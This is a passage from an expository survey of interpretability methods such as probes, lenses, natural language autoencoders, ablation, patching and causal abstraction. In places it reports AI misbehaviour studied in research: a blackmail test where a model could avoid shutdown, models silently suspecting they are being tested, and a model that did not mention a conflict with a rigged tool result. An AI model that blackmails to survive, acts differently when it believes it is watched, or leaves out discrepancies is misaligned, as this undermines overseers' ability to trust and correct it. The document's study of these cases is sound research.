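CKA(X, Y) = |YᵀX|² / ( |XᵀX| · |YᵀY| ),

where |M| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Rotating either set of activations, or multiplying all of it by one number, leaves the score unchanged.

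This makes CKA convenient for finding layers that do similar work, or for checking whether two training runs ended up with similar representations. It is a poor guide to whether a particular factor is present. Let a and b be independent factors, each 0 or 1 equally often. One network has the activation (10a, b) and another has (10a, 0). Leaving out a common multiplier, which cancels, the formula gives

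CKA = 100² / ( √(100² + 1²) × 100 ) ≈ 0.99995.

The correlation between the two lists of distances is just as close to 1, but a linear probe recovers b perfectly from the first network and does no better than chance on the second. Both scores mostly reflect whatever varies most, and 10a has a hundred times the variance of b. Two networks can therefore look nearly identical by these scores and still differ in the one factor a researcher cares about, such as whether a request is dangerous.

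### From vocabulary scores to answers in words

Probes and similarity scores require the researcher to start with a question or a comparison. Some other methods return words, so they can reveal something nobody thought to look for.

The simplest decoding method is the logit lens. A transformer normally applies its unembedding to the residual stream after the last layer, and the logit lens applies it to the stream at an earlier layer. This gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The method makes sense because every layer adds to the same stream, but early layers may write information in a form that the unembedding can't use until later layers transform it. Tuned versions therefore train a correction for each layer.

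A newer related method, the Jacobian lens, uses Jacobians, which are matrices of derivatives that record how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text to get one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. Their version sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give it, which in practice mostly means discarding bad clusters. It more reliably revealed the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

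All these lenses describe an activation as a weighted list of single tokens, whereas activation oracles can answer in sentences. An oracle is a language model trained to take an activation as part of its input and answer questions about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Training it requires questions with known answers. These often come from chats in which the first message instructs the assistant to behave in a certain way. Researchers take activations from later in the chat and use the instruction to determine the correct answers.

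When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles of this kind, rewording a question raised or lowered test scores by up to 10%. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. For example, when asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, one replied that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" because it would be memorable. Part of the difficulty is that the oracle can use the question to build a plausible answer, whatever the activation contains.

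### How natural language autoencoders work

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which they published in May 2026, to produce descriptions without any question. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it. Its prompt contains a special token, and the program puts the activation, suitably scaled, in place of that token's embedding.
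- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. It keeps the layers of the original model up to the one under study, with a learned linear map (plus a constant) at the end.

The activation usually comes from about two-thirds of the way through the model. If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error

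L = E[ |h − AR(z)|² ].

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[ |h − h̄|² ],

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text stayed garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore added a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets cut off at random points and asked it to summarise the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor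 to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start alone brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser, which writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the activation from the text. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from readable language. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the published NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

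### Invented details and an edited rhyme

An NLA's descriptions are easy to read but contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Anthropic used another model to check the descriptions' claims about the input text. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Anthropic advises looking for themes and repeated claims.

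Another test examined whether the NLA's description relates to what the model does next. Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, before Opus had written any of the second, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times. It also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt.

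The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other to get a vector Δ, and added it to the activation at that single token:

h ← h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|.

When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the failures were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

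This is evidence that the model had information about the rhyme at that point and that the description captured it. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the edit inserted the word "mouse", and the vector may simply have made that word more likely. In a second experiment, the team prompted Opus for an odd number, but its instructions included a note revealing a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more frequent, although the edit named no number. A random vector had less effect. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. Neither experiment tested the other sentences in the descriptions, so the rhyme result is not evidence that "Foolish poetry!" is true.

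### A reading or a plausible story

The training objective does not require the verbaliser's sentences to be true. In the toy network, the verbaliser could write "c is 1" whenever c is 0 and "c is 0" whenever c is 1. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swapped code, return (0, 0, 0) for "c is 1" and (1, 1, 0) for "c is 0", and achieve a perfect FVE of 1 even though every description is false.

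*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a successful round trip from activation to text and back shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly.

Anthropic's check for hidden codes does not rule this out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. The information therefore lies in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in punctuation or word order, but the swapped code for c would also survive translation into French.

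Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained a real NLA that ended up with false descriptions and good reconstructions. They ran Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, and changed only the summaries used for the warm start. Claude wrote sensible guesses for one run and was told to write nonsense related to the text for the other. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the finished descriptions.

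| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberate nonsense | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructs activations almost as well as the first, but nearly everything it writes is false. Reinforcement learning lowered the normal NLA's share of true claims from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%, though it did remove useless material. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to each of Claude's summaries, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

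Part of the explanation may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to invent everything else. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may account for most of the reconstruction, which would allow the rest of the text to be inaccurate.

These NLAs were small and had little training data, so the exact percentages may not apply to Claude. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA made true claims much more often, even though its FVE was only 0.61. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different judges, but it doesn't support the idea that a higher FVE means a more truthful description.

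A closely related method, which Slava Chalnev developed independently of Anthropic, supports the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the high score mostly as confirmation that the cycle was working, rather than that the descriptions were good.

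Studies differ on whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) saw false claims and bad writing increase in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, which they blame on rewarding a single best guess of the activation. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally well, and another fits a bell curve around 0 with variance 1. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the expected squared error is 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward. The researchers' alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. It kept the gains in useful information and limited the increase in false claims.

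### Checks from outside the autoencoder

An NLA's reconstructor is trained together with its verbaliser, so it is a poor check on whether the verbaliser's text is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also reads the same activations with a freshly trained linear probe, and assesses faithfulness one claim at a time. It also uses stories generated from fixed templates, where the true content of every activation is known exactly.

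The best support for the Claude NLAs also comes from a different kind of evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and when they looked for such examples, they found them.

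In another case, the user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had computed the answer before the tool returned its result. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, showed the same thing.

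It is harder to check a claim about what a model suspects. In a safety test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, NLA descriptions suggested that Opus regarded the scenario as constructed, though it had not written this anywhere in the transcript in question. No record exists of what Opus "really" believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether such descriptions became more or less common when they should:

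- They were more common in tests than in ordinary use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never wrote that it might be in a test. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both of which were about designing evaluations.
- Adding a vector associated with being tested made them more common, and subtracting it made them rarer.
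- Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic made them rarer or left the rate unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

This is good evidence that the descriptions respond to something related to suspicion of a test. The team acknowledges that they don't measure how strong the suspicion is. On the blackmail test itself, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of Opus's own words did, probably because it sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

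Bazzani and Mossing looked for tasks where the right answer is known and useful to an auditor. In one, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then a final question with a wrong option marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark and asked again, taking a changed answer to mean that the mark had caused the error. Another model then had to judge from the NLA description alone whether the mark was the cause. Its accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the improvements to the NLA helped. The activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and others in which NLAs and several other methods predicted the effect of prompt edits no better than the transcript alone.

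On two other tests, identifying a book's period and naming the technique behind a mathematical answer, scores rose early and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. A verbaliser can get reward by repeating the input text, which doesn't help an auditor who already has that text.

A direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the last 50 steps of training, and the accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially. When they applied the reward throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only claims that someone can check against the input, so it cannot correct false statements about what a model intends or suspects, which are usually the things people use an NLA to learn.

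Anthropic relies on methods that translate activations into text despite their limits, partly because alternatives such as reading a model's written reasoning are getting weaker. In the December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these methods in production, but Lindsey says the methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLA descriptions in audits to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

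## Whether the network uses what can be decoded

A probe can read c from h1 or from h2, but only h2 affects the toy network's output. In a large model, nobody can see this from the formulas, so researchers have to test by experiment whether the network uses the information a probe has found. They disagree about how much an experiment must show before they can say an activation represents something.

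### Three criteria for representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

- it carries information about the property;
- the network uses this information to perform its task;
- it can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding includes the criterion of misrepresentation because people often want to explain a network's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and that a researcher explains this by saying BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. The explanation makes sense only if some activation in BERT represents parts of speech and can do so incorrectly.

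In the toy network, h1 carries information about c but fails the criterion of use. The entry h2 meets all three criteria. It is never wrong on natural inputs, but if we set it to 1 while c is 0, the network outputs 3, as though c were 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the same kind of argument in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* about a circuit that compares faces. If someone overrides the internal value that stands for "these two faces match", the circuit treats two smiling faces as different.

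*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense of "information", a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Probes measure a looser, statistical relation that allows for exceptions, so a state can carry information in this sense and still sometimes be wrong.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) rejects the criterion of misrepresentation. If a map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly, a driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. Someone who reads an accurate map upside down will get lost every time. A system's performance therefore depends on both how accurate a representation is and how the system uses it.

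This objection weakens Harding's reason for the criterion more than the criterion itself. The faulty map meets the criterion because it misrepresents the side streets, and Harding says only that misrepresentation typically harms performance. Yetman's own account, like Harding's, requires more than a successful probe. It keeps the condition about information but makes the condition about use stricter. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable behaviour that persists under small changes in circumstances, and the state must play a causal role in producing that behaviour.

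Other researchers use the word "representation" more freely. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort its meanings in neuroscience, philosophy and computer science into three levels:

| Level | What a state needs | Entries of the toy network that qualify for c |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It depends statistically on the factor | h1, h2 |
| Usable | Its information is relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that later stages could read | h1, h2 |
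| Used | It has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour | h2 |

At the least restrictive level, bare information, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A linear probe is typical evidence for the "usable" level. Baker and colleagues do not regard the more demanding levels as more correct, since each level suits different research.

The levels differ in how they treat mistakes. Prism glasses that flip the image don't change the amount of information in the visual system, so that amount cannot explain why the wearer reaches to the wrong side. At the usable level, a brain area whose function is to detect faces misrepresents a power socket if it responds to the socket as a face. At the level of actual use, a researcher looks for the state that caused a particular error.

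Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, includes an experimental test in the definition of representation. Under this definition, part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating that part eliminates or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

### Ablation

An ablation replaces a unit's value with one that carries no information about the current input, often zero or the unit's average over many inputs. If c is 0 and 1 equally often, the toy network gives these results:

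| Intervention | y when c = 0 | y when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Set h1 to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Set h2 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set h2 to its average, ½ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Set h3 to 0 | 0 | 3 |

Deleting h1 changes nothing, while deleting h2 removes the effect of c. Setting h2 to its average also removes the effect, although it changes y for both inputs. Deleting h3 changes nothing because h3 is already 0, even though y would respond if h3 changed. An ablation therefore tests whether the network relies on a unit for the inputs in the experiment, not whether the unit could affect the output.

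An ablation may have no effect because the network has a backup. Suppose the output were y = 3·max(h1, h2). Deleting h1 alone would leave y unchanged because h2 would still supply c, and vice versa. Someone who tested one entry at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, when deleting both would change the output.

An ablation can also do damage unrelated to the factor. If a neuron's value always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. The output may change a lot even if the variation between 9 and 11, which carries the factor, had no effect on it. Replacing the value with its average avoids most of this damage.

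### Erasing what a linear probe can read

In real networks a factor is often spread over many neurons, and deleting a few of them may leave most of the information in place. Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead deletes the directions that a linear probe uses:

1. Train a linear probe w for the factor.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along w, so that h becomes h − (w·h / |w|²) w.
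3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Run the rest of the network on the stripped activations and see how the output changes.

Suppose the first probe on the toy network is (1, 0, 0). Removing that direction turns the activation for c = 1 from (1, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0), and y is still 3. The second probe is then (0, 1, 0), and removing it too leaves (0, 0, 0), so y is 0 whatever the value of c. Someone who stopped after one round would wrongly conclude that the output does not depend on c.

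Deleting enough directions will disturb any network, so a fair experiment also deletes the same number of random directions for comparison.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) reaches the goal in one step. Belrose and colleagues, who published it in 2023, showed that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the factor. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by squared distance. In the toy network, the two averages are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). LEACE moves both activations to (½, ½, 0), and y becomes 1.5 for every input.

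Both methods remove only information that a linear probe can decode. In the earlier example of two bits, c is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1) for c = 0, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) for c = 1. Both pairs have the mean (½, ½), so LEACE changes nothing, and a later layer can still compute c from the two bits.

Erasing one factor can also erase information about factors correlated with it. If hostile reviews tend to be long, erasing sentiment removes some of the information about length, so a change in the output could come from losing either one.

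### Patching

Patching, also called activation patching, replaces a unit's value with the one it takes on another input. The researcher runs the network on a source input and saves the unit's value, then runs the network on a base input, inserting the saved value before the remaining layers run.

With c = 1 as the source and c = 0 as the base, patching h2 gives the state (0, 1, 0) and y = 3. Patching h1 gives (1, 0, 0) and y = 0. The result for h2 is more specific than an ablation result, because the output changes to exactly the source's output. The inserted value is also one that the unit takes on real inputs. The combined state can still be unnatural, and here no natural input produces (0, 1, 0).

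To test whether a unit is sufficient to produce a behaviour, researchers copy its value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not. To test whether the behaviour needs the unit, they copy in the opposite direction. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) endorse earlier advice to do both tests.

The two tests give different results for the network with y = 3·max(h1, h2). Patching h2 from the c = 1 run into the c = 0 run raises y to 3, so h2 is sufficient. Patching h2 from the c = 0 run into the c = 1 run leaves y at 3 because h1 is still 1, so h2 is not necessary.

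### Matching a network to an algorithm

Comparing outputs cannot show that a network works through a particular series of steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it reproduces the network's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match those inside the network.

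Causal abstraction is a way to test the steps. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, assigns each one to part of the network, and checks that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm has two inner variables:

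- B1 records whether the first pair match.
- B2 records whether the second pair match.

It answers "alike" if B1 and B2 are equal.

A small network, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, takes four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden neurons compute

a = |x1 − x2| and b = |x3 − x4|,

and its output is

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

We take y = 0 to mean "alike". If both pairs match, a and b are 0 and so is y. If neither matches, both are 1, the second argument of the maximum is −1.98, so y is again 0. If only one pair matches, y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "not alike".

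The hypothesis is that a carries B1. Let the base input be (0, 0, 1, 1), where both pairs match, and the source input be (0, 1, 1, 1), where only the second pair matches. Patching a from the source gives a = 1 and b = 0, so y is 0.01 and the network answers "not alike". In the algorithm, we set B1 to its value for the source and leave B2 unchanged, and the answer is also "not alike". Making the same swap in the network and the algorithm is called an interchange intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both give the same answer for every such swap, including swaps of several variables at once.

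Interchange intervention accuracy measures how close a network comes to this:

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested).

One possible algorithm for the toy network stores c in a variable v and returns 3v. There are four combinations of base and source. Patching h2 always gives three times the source's c, as the algorithm requires, so the IIA is 4/4 = 100%. Patching h1 leaves y at three times the base's c, which is correct only when the two inputs have the same c, so the IIA is 2/4 = 50%. An IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even a unit that the network ignores scores 50% on this test.

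Training rarely gives each variable its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the matching task, no grouping of neurons corresponded to the algorithm, but rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation. If the variable lies along a single direction u of length 1, the swap is

h_new = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base) u.

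This gives the base activation the source's component along u and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts u by gradient descent until the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible. For variables that need several dimensions, it learns a full rotation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs.

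### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's other discs. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the state of the whole board.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li and colleagues, describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves such as "E6", without the rules or any picture of the board. It learned to continue games with legal moves, and Yetman notes that its success rate reached 99.99%. When the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on an unrestricted set, it still scored 99.98%, so it could not have been looking up memorised games. These results make an internal representation of the board plausible,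 but they are based only on the model's outputs.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to decode the state of each square from the model's activations. Non-linear probes were highly accurate, but linear ones did poorly. To test whether the model used this information, the team altered the activations until the probe decoded a different board, for example one on which a disc had changed colour, and let the model continue. In the situations they tested, this shifted the model's predictions towards moves that were legal on the altered board.

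The experiment is convincing because the rules of Othello determine which moves should become legal after each edit, so the researchers could check for a specific change in the output. The edited activations also satisfy Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, since they led the model to predict moves that were legal on a different board from the one the game had produced.

Nanda and colleagues explained the failure of the linear probes in 2023. The probes had been trained to predict whether a disc was black or white, but the model represents whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Working out a disc's colour requires combining this with whose turn it is, just as c combined two bits in the LEACE example. Linear probes worked when the labels were "mine" and "theirs". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that interventions along these probes'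 directions changed the model's behaviour, and that another linear probe could read which discs a move had just flipped.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier work. The results are evidence that several different models encode the board, but the claim that the models use it still depends on the interventions.

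*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a model that tracks a changing world. The model is also unusually easy to test, because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal after someone edits its internal representation of the board. Experiments on ordinary language rarely have such a clear standard for what a model should write after an edit.

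### When patching along a direction misleads

Makelov, Lange and colleagues argued in 2024 that patching along a direction can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the patch changes the output by a route that the network does not normally use. The toy network has such a direction,

u = (1, 0, 1)/√2,

which mixes h1 and h3. Let the source be c = 1, with activation (1, 1, 0), and the base c = 0, with activation (0, 0, 0). The reading of the source along u is 1/√2, so the patched activation is

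(1/√2) u = (½, 0, ½),

and the output is y = 3×0 + 3×½ = 1.5.

The patch moved the output halfway to 3 even though it did not change h2, the only entry through which c normally affects y. The h1 part of u picks up the difference between the two inputs, and the h3 part turns that difference into a change in the output.

For a single direction that leaves h2 alone, 1.5 is the largest possible effect. But a search such as DAS can also use directions that include a little of h2. Take u = (2, 1, 2)/3. The source's reading is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so the patched activation is u itself and

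y = 3×⅓ + 3×⅔ = 3.

The reverse patch, from c = 0 into c = 1, gives (⅓, ⅔, −⅔) and y = 0. The IIA is therefore 100%, even though two-thirds of the effect passes through h3.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some explanations that everyone would find reasonable also meet it. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov's team had trained and tested its directions. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the criticism and the reply. If the reply is right, such illusions may be less common than the criticism suggests. But the arithmetic above still holds, so a high IIA cannot rule out an illusion.

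One check is to remove the part of u that cannot affect the output, rescale what is left to length 1 and repeat the patch. In the toy network that part includes h1:

| Direction | y after the patch | Direction without h1 | y after the new patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 1.5 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| (2, 1, 2)/3 | 3 | (0, 1, 2)/√5 | 1.8 |

Only the first direction keeps its full effect. Given Wu and colleagues' reply, a drop in effect is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of an illusion. Comparing patched activations with natural ones also helps. Here the misleading patches make h3 nonzero, which never happens on a natural input.

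### When any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is a restricted way of redefining variables. If any reversible function is allowed, causal abstraction becomes much easier to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit for the matching task that has two inner values. The first, d1, is 1 if the first pair match. The second, d2, is the final answer, with 1 for "alike", and the circuit copies it to the output. No part of the circuit computes whether the second pair match.

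We can nevertheless define a variable b2 that is 1 when d1 and d2 are equal and 0 otherwise. On every input, b2 correctly indicates whether the second pair matches. To set b2 to 0 while d1 is 1, we set d2 to 0, and the circuit answers "not alike", just as the original algorithm would. With this relabelling, every interchange intervention succeeds, so the circuit counts as implementing an algorithm that includes a step the circuit seems to lack.

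Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is a general problem. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
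- The network solves the task.

Then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some reversible function of the activations gives a perfect match on interchange interventions. The proof relies on each activation identifying its input. The function can therefore itself compute the answer the algorithm would give after any swap and supply an activation that produces this answer.

The team also tested whether such functions can be learned. They used a three-layer network that performed the matching task with over 99% accuracy. With rotations, the IIA fell substantially at the third layer, which might suggest that the variables were no longer there. With flexible non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect at every layer. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA above 80%.

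They obtained a starker result with Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Of the trained models, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters could do the task, but the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size when the weights were random. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

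Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to the argument over how powerful a probe should be. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, a perfect match is uninformative.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even the permissive notion of implementation, but argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports them. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the learned map had a low IIA. By contrast, variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency, in work by Huang and others that Geiger and colleagues cite.

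They are less convincing when they describe the required maps as strikingly difficult to learn. That is true of one algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first input and whose score stayed at about 50%. But the scores for the other algorithms and for Pythia were nearly perfect.

Linear maps are a sensible default, since with Pythia they approached a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. But using them assumes that networks store variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues found that even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. A high IIA is therefore much stronger evidence if the same search fails on a network with random weights and the match holds for new kinds of input.

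### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues organise these distinctions using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has rungs for association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests:

| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
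|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

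Probes and similarity scores provide evidence of association. Ablation, erasure, patching, interchange interventions and steering provide evidence of the effects of intervention, the middle rung of the causal ladder. Steering also raises questions about control.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very hard to verify. In one respect they are easier to check in a network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what the model writes, while nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Claims about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", remain hard to check because many different changes to the activations could count as recognising the harm, and they may lead to different answers.

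The same difficulty affects claims that a unit is necessary. In the network with y = 3·max(h1, h2), whether y would have been 0 without h2 depends on whether h1 keeps its value. Joshi and colleagues therefore insist that researchers who claim a unit is necessary specify what stays fixed. To claim that a set of units is "the" mechanism, a researcher must also rule out other sets that would work equally well.

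The team examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models to see how carefully researchers observe these limits. For about half, the wording could suggest more than the method had established, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The team presents this as a pilot study and attributes the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. The mismatch also depends on how one reads the verbs. "Layer 12 encodes sentiment" is a modest claim if it means that a probe can read sentiment there, but a much stronger one if it means that the model relies on layer 12 to judge a review.

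## Neurons, directions and learned features as units of meaning

Someone who claims that layer 12 encodes sentiment has not yet said which part of the layer's activation represents it. A candidate for that part is called a unit. It may be a single neuron, a direction that involves many neurons, or an entry in a dictionary learned by a second model. The choice of unit matters when someone modifies it to change the sentiment, because anything else the unit represents will change too.

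### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Neurons look like natural units because the network applies its non-linear function to each of them separately. Unlike rotating the residual stream, rotating the hidden layer of an MLP would generally change the model's behaviour, which gives some reason to expect factors to line up with single neurons in that layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) usually reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture makes special in this way.

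Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. For years the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more factors than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all perpendicular.

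Take three factors and a layer with only two neurons. Give each factor a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (−½, √3/2), w3 = (−½, −√3/2).

If the factors have strengths a1, a2 and a3, the activation is h = a1·w1 + a2·w2 + a3·w3. The dot product of any two of the directions is −½, so

w1·h = a1 − ½a2 − ½a3.

Reading one factor picks up minus one half of each of the others.

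| Factors present at strength 1 | w1·h | w2·h | w3·h |
|---|---|---|---|
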